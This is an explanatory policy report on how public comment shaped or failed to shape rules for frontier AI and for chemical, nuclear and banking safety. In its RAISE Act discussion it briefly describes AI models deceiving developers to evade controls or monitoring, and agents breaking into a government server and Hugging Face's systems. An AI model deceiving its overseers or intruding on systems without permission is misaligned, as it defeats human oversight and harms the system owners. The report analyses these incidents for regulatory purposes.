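The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports. That gave the bureau 101 days to read the comments, answer the significant ones and get a final text through review. The mine-shelter rule had taken more than four months to go from its last comments to its final text.

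A longer comment period would have made this harder, since the 60 days that earlier executive orders recommended would have left the bureau with 71 days. The bureau might have done better to publish the proposal sooner, because it could have learned from companies' answers to a compulsory survey it sent them on the same subjects in January 2024. The department did finish a rule on chip exports in January 2025, but without first taking comments on a proposal.

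The bureau had based the rule on the Defense Production Act as well as the revoked order. That 1950 law, which lets presidents demand information from industry, remained in force, so the new administration could still have issued the rule. The rule most likely disappeared for political reasons, and its disappearance doesn't show whether the comments were good or whether the bureau would have listened to them.

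### Draft guidance on misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, was working on voluntary guidance at the same time. The guidance, NIST AI 800-1, advises developers on how to keep people from misusing their models, for instance to make weapons or attack computer systems. NIST published a first draft in July 2024, took comments on it, and published a revised draft in January 2025, so we can at least see what changed.

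One change was a greater emphasis on marginal risk, which NIST attributed to comments. This is plausible, because many organisations had recommended the same idea to NTIA a few months earlier. But NTIA, which is in the same department as NIST, published a report adopting the idea only days after NIST's first draft, so NIST's staff could have taken it from NTIA instead.

NIST also added more detailed advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Specialists' comments should be most valuable for this kind of revision, because the obstacles to making a pathogen are quite different from those to breaking into a bank's computers. The second comment period opened five days before the change of government and closed in March 2025, so the comments went to a different administration from the one that had asked for them.

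### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the new administration asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. It received more than 10,000 comments, about 30 times as many as NTIA had. The request covered almost every AI topic, from energy and chips to copyright and national security, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were concerned about catastrophes. A comment from an artist who objected to companies training models on her work would count the same as one from a biologist worried about engineered viruses.

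Trump had already set the plan's goal in a January executive order, which made it national policy to strengthen American dominance in AI. Commenters could suggest ways to reach this goal or warn of its dangers, but the administration wasn't asking whether to pursue it.

The White House published the plan in July 2025. Most of it is about developing and using AI faster, but it also addresses catastrophic risk. It calls on the government to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons, and to improve the screening of people who order synthetic DNA. It also supports open-weight models, as NTIA had.

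Some commenters had asked for measures like these, but Biden's executive order had already addressed testing and DNA screening, so both ideas were familiar in Washington long before the consultation. As with NTIA's report, there was no earlier draft for comparison.

### What a change of government can undo

If the election had gone the other way, Commerce might well have finished its rule, and the same comments would have looked much more influential. But before the new administration took over, NTIA officials had already chosen to give people 30 days to answer 52 sub-questions, and to say very little about individual commenters in the report they published six months before Trump took office. They could have made better choices about participation under the same president.

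A final rule would have been harder to undo than a proposal, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal a final rule. Congress can cancel some recent rules more quickly, but it has to hold a vote. A president can sign or revoke an executive order without consulting anyone. Biden ordered developers to report to the government, and Trump later revoked that order, both without a comment period. Between those two decisions, the government asked the public only about the details of the reporting.

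## How were the detailed duties of frontier developers written in the EU and New York?

The US government never finished its reporting rule, but the European Union and New York went further. The EU asked independent experts to write the detailed duties, with comments from about 1,000 participants. In New York, the governor and the legislature negotiated most of the details, and a state agency has been writing the rest.

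### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The Act leaves most of the details of how developers should meet these duties to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

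The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online in September 2024, including academics, campaigners, and representatives of developers and other companies. The participants then split into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright; assessing systemic risks; reducing those risks by technical means; and governing them inside a company.

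The chairs published three drafts before the final text.

| Version | Published | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 19 days |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | None |

These periods were short for such long technical documents, but participants could see what the chairs had done with their earlier comments and comment again. A US agency usually holds one round of comment, and it risks losing in court if the final rule departs too far from the proposal. The chairs could reorganise the whole code between drafts, but they had no legal duty to answer significant comments, so a participant whose argument was dropped might never learn why.

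### One duty through the drafts

Independent outside evaluation is a useful duty to trace through the drafting, because developers and safety groups disagreed about it. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't clearly require anyone else to do so. Its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests either could be enough.

The first draft went further and called for developers to have independent experts test a model with systemic risk before release, and to allow more outside assessment later. It left many practical questions open, such as who would count as qualified. The second draft kept outside assessment among the developers' commitments.

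In the third draft, developers still had to obtain an outside assessment before release, unless they could show that the model was safe enough under the code's criteria. After release, they had to enable outsiders to explore the model for risks that nobody had looked for.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the third draft still included external risk assessments, which it called burdensome. Industry argued on legal grounds that a code explaining the AI Act shouldn't add duties to it. AI safety organisations such as SaferAI and The Future Society pressed for stronger outside scrutiny. They had a good practical argument, since a developer that assesses its own risks has a reason to stop looking once the results are reassuring.

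The final code kept the duty to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards.

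Neither side got everything it asked for. The exceptions made the duty easier to meet, as industry wanted, but they may have been added for other reasons. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons, so a rule that required an evaluator for every release might have been impossible to follow. An evaluator could have raised that problem as easily as a developer. We also can't tell how hard developers will search for evaluators if finding none excuses them.

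### Private workshops for developers

Besides the working groups, the chairs held separate workshops with the companies that develop general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers could talk directly to the chairs. Most other participants, they wrote, had to type questions into an online tool during large meetings and vote for the ones they wanted answered.

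Before the drafting began, the AI Office explained that it was inviting the developers to additional meetings because the code would apply to them. It promised that the other participants would get the minutes.

That is a reasonable argument for consulting developers, but a weaker one for consulting them separately. If a company tells the chairs that outside testing would delay a release by three months, an experienced evaluator may know that two weeks is enough, but she can respond only if she is at the meeting or learns of the claim soon enough. Minutes might leave out the figure or arrive after the chairs have turned to other issues. Evaluators would have been particularly useful in a workshop on outside evaluation, since they know how much access they need.

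The duty survived, so developers didn't control the text. But the complaint was about access, which can help a company a lot even if it doesn't win every argument. As with the EPA's chemical-testing rules, we can't tell from the published drafts what the companies achieved before those drafts came out.

### New York's law came from a negotiation

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 after months of negotiations, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it.

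The amendments amounted to a new law, because they repealed the Act's main provisions and replaced them with a text much closer to California's. The New York State Senate (2026) printed the bill on January 8, and Hochul signed it on March 27. People could write to their legislators in those 78 days, but nobody had to publish a response, because notice-and-comment requirements apply to agencies, not legislatures.

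The new text is stricter than California's in some respects, such as giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It requires less outside evaluation than the EU's code. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that barely uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois has passed a law that does require independent audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

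### Did the registration and quarterly reports go through rulemaking?

The RAISE Act created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to carry out the law. DIGIT may make rules "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's law gives no agency such broad power.

The New York State Senate's text already requires registration and quarterly reports, so DIGIT didn't need to make a rule for either. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Every three months, they must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

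DFS supplied the remaining details. According to a compliance guide in the National Law Review, "current DFS guidance" sets the filing deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, and DFS "directs" large developers to register by January 1, 2027. The guide mentions no proposed regulation or comment period for either requirement. DFS therefore appears to have set the filing deadline through guidance, without a formal rulemaking.

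| Detail | Who decided it? | How? |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must register and renew every two years | Legislature and governor | The Act |
| What the registration form looks like | DIGIT | The Act lets DIGIT prescribe the form |
| Summaries every three months | Legislature and governor | The Act |
| Summaries due 30 days after the quarter | DFS | Guidance |
| A different schedule for one developer | That developer and DIGIT | Written agreement |
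| Further reporting duties | DIGIT, if it chooses | Regulation |

New York's administrative procedure act normally requires an agency that proposes a rule to take comments for at least 60 days and then publish an assessment of the issues they raised. Forms, instructions and explanatory guidance with no legal effect of their own are exempt. A filing date is a borderline case between explaining a duty and adding to it, though a lawsuit over one would be strange.

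There was also little time for public comment. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The law took effect 52 days later, on January 1, so a 60-day comment period starting the day the portal opened would still have been open when it did.

DFS has often published non-binding guidance for the banks and insurers it already regulates, then used that guidance as the benchmark in its inspections and enforcement, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*. If the department treats AI developers the same way, they may end up following detailed standards that only the companies that called it had any influence on.

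The schedule for quarterly summaries is more worrying. A developer can ask for another "reasonable schedule", which replaces the quarterly one if DIGIT agrees in writing. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to consider asking for less frequent summaries. The Act doesn't require DIGIT to tell the public about such a request or give its reasons for agreeing.

Even on the normal schedule, a summary of an assessment from early January could arrive on April 30, almost four months later. If DIGIT let a developer report once a year with the same 30 days to file, the delay could reach nearly 13 months. DIGIT may have good reasons to allow annual reporting, for instance if a developer hasn't changed how it uses its models. It could publish those reasons without revealing anything from the summaries.

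### What a comment period could still fix

The RAISE Act's biggest gap is probably in its definition of a critical safety incident. An incident qualifies if it falls into one of four groups:

- someone gets at, changes or steals a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
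- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth group leaves out deception during a test designed to elicit it.

The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have qualified as a reportable incident. It hurt nobody, and the published accounts describe an agent breaking into a government's server, not deceiving OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. Lawyers could also dispute whether the agents had deceived anyone. The short 72-hour deadline doesn't help if the developer decides that nothing reportable has happened.

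DIGIT could probably close some of this gap with a rule, because the Act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's computer system without permission. Operators of hospitals, web hosts and government portals could say which details they would need to limit the damage, and developers could say how many trivial cases the wording would catch. OSHA learned from commenters on practical questions like these.

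An outside reader might also have noticed a likely drafting error. The Act exempts reports about the internal use of models from the state's freedom-of-information law, but for these reports it cites the section on transparency, when the duty to send the summaries is in the next section, on reporting. A court might well read the exemption as the legislature presumably meant it, but a developer deciding how frank to be in a confidential summary would prefer not to depend on that, and DIGIT can't correct a statute by issuing guidance.

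### Anyone can report an incident

Members of the public can also take part after the rules are made, because DIGIT must provide a way for both them and developers to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

This could bring in evidence that a comment period never would, because incident reports describe things that have happened, while comments on a draft rule are mostly predictions. For example, a hospital's security team might trace an attack on its network to an AI agent before the developer notices anything.

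The definition makes this hard for someone outside the company. To explain why an incident qualifies, they might need to know that a model had deceived its developer, and the proof would usually be in the developer's own logs. An employee could know, but the RAISE Act, unlike California's law, has no section protecting whistleblowers. New York's general employment law may protect her, though she would be wise to ask a lawyer before reporting.

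DIGIT also has no duty to read what the public sends. It "shall" review the developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. This difference is sensible, because many people will report chatbots that gave them wrong answers, and an office that had to investigate every complaint could miss a real emergency. WRFA, a local radio station, reported in September 2026 that Governor Hochul had just announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, though DFS staff were already working on the law and more people were due to join.

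But reading a report takes much less time than investigating it. If DIGIT received 10,000 reports from the public in a year and spent three minutes on each, reading them would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. It could look into the few that describe something new and close the rest. Since one report might be the only warning of a serious problem, the office should commit to reading them all, even though the Act doesn't require it.

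People who report incidents may never find out what happened to their reports, which are exempt from the freedom-of-information law for understandable security reasons. From January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, along with any changes to the law that it recommends. WRFA describes this as a public report that will summarise the reports DIGIT has received, which is more than the Act requires. If DIGIT also published how many reports came from the public, how many it read and how many led to action, people could judge whether the system works.

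Members of the public can't sue a developer for breaking the Act. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If DIGIT ignores a good report, the person who sent it can still complain to a legislator or a journalist.

The state has arranged for some outside expertise. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre could also help DIGIT judge which public reports are technically plausible without relying on the developer involved.

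### Washington at the end of 2026

The federal government might still override New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". He issued the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025 without a comment period. But the order also told the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. If the FCC proposed a binding standard, it would normally have to take public comments, and New Yorkers could use them to defend the 72-hour deadline or their right to report incidents.

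Congress could also write a national standard. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require the largest developers to publish reports on their models, disclose safety incidents and submit to independent audits. OpenAI supports the audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

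The auditor would have to decide whether a company's safety procedures were good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, but an auditor has no special authority to decide what level is acceptable for everyone else. CBS News mentions no comment period in the bill. The APA would normally require notice and comment if Congress told an agency to set the level in a binding rule, but would give the public no right to comment if Congress left the level to auditors or to standards that the industry wrote.

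Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. Politico reported in October 2026 that the company's representatives had quietly shown it to lawmakers, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

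The reported terms don't include public comment. That is sensible for decisions to suspend a model, because a 30-day comment period would be too long to wait if the model were about to help someone release a pathogen. The case for comment is much stronger when the department decides who can register as an evaluator, what they must test and how independent they must be. The reported bill covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, but the report doesn't mention chemical weapons, which New York's law includes. A chemist reading a published draft might ask why, but when a company circulates a draft privately, only the people who receive it can raise such questions.

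The voluntary White House accord has no comment procedure either. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Because the accord isn't a regulation, the APA didn't require anyone to publish a draft. The companies can also abandon it without consulting the public, which an agency normally couldn't do with a binding rule.

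## Did public comment improve rules against chemical, nuclear and banking disasters?

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether public comment makes anyone safer, but rules against disasters at chemical plants, nuclear reactors and banks have a longer history. In all three fields, a disaster led officials to add safeguards, and later officials removed or loosened some of them. Comments corrected mistakes and added evidence, but disasters and elections had more influence on which safeguards survived.

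### Chemical plants

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to write rules to prevent accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. The agency's 1996 Risk Management Program covers plants that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances. These plants must work out what could go wrong, take steps to prevent it, and file a risk management plan.

The 1996 rule made these plans public, including their estimates of how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people live within range. As Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) recounts, Congress limited public access to these estimates in 1999. It feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. People can still read the estimates in federal reading rooms, but most won't make that trip before writing a comment.

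The limit may have been wise, but it made public comment less useful. A family that doesn't know a chlorine cloud could reach its street has little reason to comment on a rule about chlorine. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen pose the same problem.

In April 2013 a fertiliser facility exploded in the town of West, Texas. The blast killed 15 people, injured more than 200 and destroyed over 150 buildings, including three schools, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. In response, President Obama later that year ordered agencies to improve chemical safety, and the EPA published new safeguards in January 2017, a week before he left office. The chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, wasn't on the EPA programme's list of covered chemicals, and the new rule didn't add it.

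The Trump administration then rescinded most of the 2017 safeguards in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024. In February 2026, EPA proposed removing or weakening most of them again in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The table draws on National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) and Mondaq.

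| Safeguard | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of safer technology | Added for some industries | Removed | Restored; some plants must also adopt a safer measure | Only for new processes |
| Audits by outsiders | Added in some circumstances | Removed | Restored | Remove, or keep only for plants with two accidents in five years |
| Information for the public | Added | Cut back | Plants must answer requests | A government website with limited search and no map |
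| Workers' authority to stop dangerous work | – | – | Added | Removed |
| Explicit review of natural hazards | – | – | Added | Removed |

No plant has ever had to comply with most of these safeguards. The 2017 rule gave companies until 2021 or 2022 to comply with its main provisions, and the next administration rescinded them before those deadlines. According to Mondaq, one exception was a duty to coordinate with local emergency services, which took effect in 2018. Companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 rule. The EPA has said it expects to finish its new rule in late 2026, though Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described it as a proposal in August.

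### What residents, workers and industry told the EPA

The 2026 proposal drew immediate reactions. Bennett-Steele (2026), in *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule*, reports that Oklahoma's attorney general called the 2024 rule "an egregious overreach", while the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the administration of putting the chemical industry ahead of safety. The agency could learn from these statements who supported the proposal and who opposed it, but not how to prevent an accident.

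Industry did offer some evidence at a public hearing on March 10, where a representative of the American Chemistry Council said that its members had reported a record low number of unplanned releases in 2024, down 22% since 2017. Companies know about small releases that outsiders wouldn't notice, so the agency should want these figures. But they are self-reported, and fewer small releases don't necessarily mean a lower chance of a large explosion.

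Workers and campaigners for residents spoke against the proposal in Washington later that month. They wanted to keep workers' right to stop dangerous jobs and be consulted about hazards, and residents' access to information about what plants store. Both would also improve future comments. Workers with those rights have more reason to notice and report hazards, and residents with that information can tell the agency whether their school has an evacuation plan for an accident involving those chemicals. The New Lede reported that about 177 million Americans live in areas that an accident could affect.

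The best argument over evidence was about the EPA's own accident figures. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, which the agency took as a sign that the programme had worked well enough without the 2024 safeguards. The Environmental Protection Network objected in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the figures predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents in those years had affected people or property outside the plants.

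The EPA's point was that accidents fell without the new safeguards, so the timing doesn't refute it. But accidents might have fallen further with them. The 335 accidents are a better objection than the timing, because they show there was still harm to prevent.

Earthjustice counts 90 deaths and more than 19,000 injuries at these facilities between 2004 and 2020, or about five deaths a year. The EPA expects its rollback to save over $200 million a year. Neither figure gives the agency much information about the worst accidents. Even at $14 million per life, twice the value US health regulators were using when Posner wrote his book, the recorded deaths come to about $74 million a year. So preventing deaths at that rate would not cover the cost of the safeguards. They would also have to prevent enough injuries, evacuations and damage, or make a much larger disaster less likely.

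Evidence about how bad an accident could get would therefore be more useful than another count of ordinary accidents. Residents could ask about it, but Congress made most of that information harder to get in 1999.

The same problem affects the EPA's case for dropping the explicit review of natural hazards. The agency noted that only about 3% of reportable accidents involved such hazards. But one hurricane can damage many plants at once and block the roads that rescuers need, so natural hazards may cause a larger share of the harm than of the accidents.

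The EPA did leave open to commenters whether it should drop outside audits altogether or require them only after a plant has had two accidents in five years. If the 81 accidents a year were spread at random over the 11,000 plants, only about seven plants would have two or more in any five-year period. The true number would be higher because badly run plants have more than their share of accidents. Even so, the rule would miss a plant whose first accident was a catastrophe. A commenter who knew how often small accidents precede large ones could help the agency choose a better trigger.

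The comment period on the EPA's proposed rollback closed on May 11. About two weeks later, Los Angeles had four chemical emergencies over the Memorial Day weekend. In one, a tank at risk of exploding forced 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools to evacuate, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026), a commentary that opposes the rollback. If the EPA keeps more safeguards than it proposed to, the evacuation may have influenced that decision as much as any comment did.

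### The rule followed the president

Every version of the chemical rule went through notice and comment, and every version followed the policy of the president in office. If comments had determined the results, the evidence would have had to reverse in 2019, again by 2024 and again by 2026. Some evidence did change, since accidents became less common. But when the EPA rescinded the audits and technology studies in 2019, saying it no longer considered them "reasonable or practicable", it had no new experience of how well they worked, because plants hadn't yet had to carry them out.

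Comments may still have improved details within each round of rulemaking. They may also have influenced the next administration, because the evidence environmental groups submitted on a rule they lost remains in the docket. But election results were a better predictor than the docket of which audits the law would require five years later.

### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded without waiting for a rulemaking. In March 2012 it ordered American plants to prepare for an event that disables their normal and emergency power, and to install instruments that show the water level in their used-fuel pools.

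The commission then set out to turn these orders into a permanent rule on "beyond-design-basis events", which are more severe than a plant's designers had planned for. The public could take part early. In July 2011, the Natural Resources Defense Council filed five petitions, each asking the NRC to adopt a recommendation that its own task force had just made. A citizen, Thomas Popik, had asked for a rule to keep fuel pools cool if a solar storm caused a very long power cut, and the rule dealt with part of his request.

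The NRC published its proposal in November 2015, gave people 90 days to respond, and received 20 submissions. The NRC's *Draft Final Rule—Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), a staff memo to the commissioners, explains what the staff did with them.

An objection from commenters led the NRC staff to correct a mistake in the proposal's legal justification. The proposal would have required plants to be able to estimate the radiation dose from several sources at once, such as two reactors leaking together. Commenters questioned whether this met the NRC's backfit rule, which limits new requirements for existing plants. A new requirement must generally be necessary for adequate protection of the public, bring a plant into compliance with existing rules, or increase safety substantially at a justified cost. The staff reconsidered, decided that the dose requirement failed this test,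 and removed it.

Correcting that error also removed a safeguard. Several reactors failed together at Fukushima, so the requirement addressed a real problem. Correcting a mistake about the law or the costs can leave the public with less protection. Whether the final rule was better depends on how much the estimates would have helped in an emergency.

Other comments made the rule easier to comply with. The agency had asked whether two years gave plants enough time, and after hearing the answers its staff added a way to adjust the schedule. The staff also let a plant tailor its emergency plan to the event. For example, a plan for a severe flood need not assume a total loss of power if the flood wouldn't cause one at that site.

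Two NRC employees commented publicly that plants should plan for losing direct-current power as well as alternating current. Batteries supply direct current to instruments and controls, and the flooding at Fukushima disabled batteries as well as generators. The staff replied that this assumption would not make plants substantially safer than the 2012 order already had. The two employees filed a formal objection, which the staff sent to the commissioners with the draft.

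### What the commissioners removed

The staff sent its draft to the commissioners in December 2016. The commissioners adopted a shorter rule by three votes to two in January 2019, nearly three years after the comment period closed.

| Subject | Staff's draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping fuel cool after a loss of all alternating-current power | Required | Required |
| Measuring the water level in fuel pools | Required | Required |
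| Planning for newly estimated floods and earthquakes | Required | Left to reviews of individual plants |
| Combining new plans with existing emergency procedures | Required | Left to guidance |
| Staffing, communications and drills | Required | Left to guidance |

According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2019), the majority of commissioners concluded that the 2012 orders already provided adequate protection and that nobody had produced new information to the contrary. They saw no basis for concluding that moving measures such as drills from guidance into a binding rule would make plants substantially safer. They also noted that each plant was already reviewing its flood and earthquake risks, and that the NRC could still suspend or modify a licence if a review found a serious problem. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident*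 (2019) likewise attributes the cuts to the backfit rule.

Two commissioners, Stephen Burns and Jeff Baran, dissented. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that Burns thought the changes would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima. He pointed out that the commission had approved a staff recommendation in 2015 that plants take newly estimated flood hazards into account. The majority answered that such an internal memo shouldn't impose requirements on plants. Baran objected to dropping several requirements, including one that plants integrate their emergency plans.

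The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) focused on natural hazards. Decades earlier, engineers had used now-outdated methods to estimate the floods and earthquakes that many plants must withstand. The group wanted the rule to make plants prepare for the hazards they face today.

The majority had a fair point that a binding rule brings little immediate benefit if plants already follow the guidance. But a rule would also protect against neglect later, when managers want to save money and few of them remember Fukushima. A calculation that assumes plants will keep behaving as they do today leaves out this benefit, which is hard to quantify and would have been hard for commenters to prove.

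A change of government probably explains the cuts better than the comments do. When the staff submitted its draft, the commission's three members were Burns, Baran and Kristine Svinicki. President Trump later made Svinicki chair and appointed two more commissioners, who joined her in the majority. If the original three had voted in 2016 as they later did, the staff's draft would have passed by two votes to one. Commenters had brought up the backfit rule, but they mainly persuaded the staff to drop a different requirement.

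The Fukushima disaster explains most of what remained in the final rule. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* (2019) reports that the rule requires plants to keep the fuel cool after losing all power and to monitor the pools. These requirements are close to what the commission ordered in 2012. According to the commissioners, operating plants had already made most of the improvements by the end of 2016. The 20 submissions mainly affected the details and the schedule.

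### Thousands of letters about the Volcker rule

The Volcker rule began with public anger rather than public comment. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks from speculating with their own money (proprietary trading) and to limit their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Krawiec and Liu recount in *The Volcker Rule* that senior Obama administration officials first resisted the idea because they thought other reforms would control risky banks. As public discontent over the 2008 financial crisis continued, President Obama endorsed it in January 2010, and Congress included it in the Dodd-Frank Act that July.

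The Dodd-Frank Act left much of the detail to regulators. A new council of financial regulators first had to study how to apply the rule, and in October 2010 it gave the public 30 days to comment. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec analysed the letters and the meetings that agencies held before they proposed a rule. Researchers usually can't see this stage, but the agencies published logs of their meetings about Dodd-Frank.

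The council received about 8,000 letters, of which 7,316 were versions of one form letter promoted by three campaign groups. Officials recognized about 6,550 of these versions and described all the other letters as individual perspectives. Krawiec and her assistants read those other letters and found that over half of the ones from individuals were the same form letter with small changes, such as an added sentence about losing a job.

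That left 515 original letters from individuals. They averaged 86 words, and the shortest was one word, "regulate". Together they came to about 44,000 words, little more than twice the length of one 19,500-word letter from a trade association for securities firms.

Letters from individuals were mostly angry. People called bankers criminals, demanded arrests and complained that politicians served big business. Krawiec found no substantive guidance in these letters on how to interpret the rule, and little sign that the writers understood proprietary trading. Financial firms and their associations sent long letters that cited statutes, cases and data. But additional industry letters didn't always add information, because firms of the same kind made much the same arguments.

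### Who got into the room

The meetings were even more one-sided. Pierce noted, from the same research, that financial institutions or their representatives accounted for 93.1% of contacts. JP Morgan Chase alone had 27, while public interest groups, unions, the rule's Senate sponsors and Paul Volcker had 31 between them. The chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and two of her senior staff with no other bankers present, whereas public interest groups and unions usually attended in groups.

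Industry was far ahead in both Krawiec's figures and The Nation's, but the size of the gap depends on how one counts, because Krawiec's figures can include a single meeting with many firms many times. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counted at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups over three years and 18 with groups that supported reform.

Krawiec also looked for conflicts within the industry that might have helped regulators hear both sides. Hedge funds might have wanted a strict rule because they compete with banks' trading desks, but they mostly worried about losing banks' investments. Large investors might have wanted one too, because a bank that trades for itself can have interests opposed to its customers', but they hardly took part. Unlike the broadcasters in the FCC's rulemakings, these firms rarely checked one another's claims.

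Krawiec measured contact but not influence, so the meetings may not have changed the proposal. But they usually did not include the people who could have told regulators which of the banks' claims were wrong.

### The fight over market making

The agencies published their proposal in October 2011. Over the next two years they held 947 meetings on it. About 11% were with public interest groups, a larger share than before the proposal. The agencies also received 18,450 letters, but Krawiec and Liu counted only 381 that were not form letters. Individuals wrote about 70 of those.

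Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule* credits the campaign group Public Citizen with more than 15,700 of the letters. In one version, reprinted in Fortune's *Volcker Rule comments* (2012), supporters asked for automatic penalties and no exemption that would undermine the ban. Regulators could learn from this that supporters worried about loopholes, but they could not learn how to close them.

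The most contested loophole was an exemption for market making. A bank makes a market when it stands ready to buy a bond from one customer and sell it to another. It has to hold some bonds in between and gains if their price rises, so from the outside market making can look just like a bet on the price. Narrowing the exemption makes it harder for banks to pass off bets as market making, but it may also make it harder for customers to find a buyer when they need one.

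Nearly a third of the letters that Krawiec and Liu analysed for content discussed this exemption. In a study commissioned by a trade association, the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie warned that the proposal would make securities harder to trade and the financial system less stable. Sixteen commenters relied on the study and ten challenged it. Some critics argued that firms outside the rule would take over the banks' role. Volcker argued that a market with somewhat less trading might be better.

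This exchange improved the evidence before the agencies. The industry's study alone would have given officials an estimate of the harm without the reasons to doubt it. The comments left the question open, but they showed that the answer depended on whether other firms would replace the banks, which researchers could investigate.

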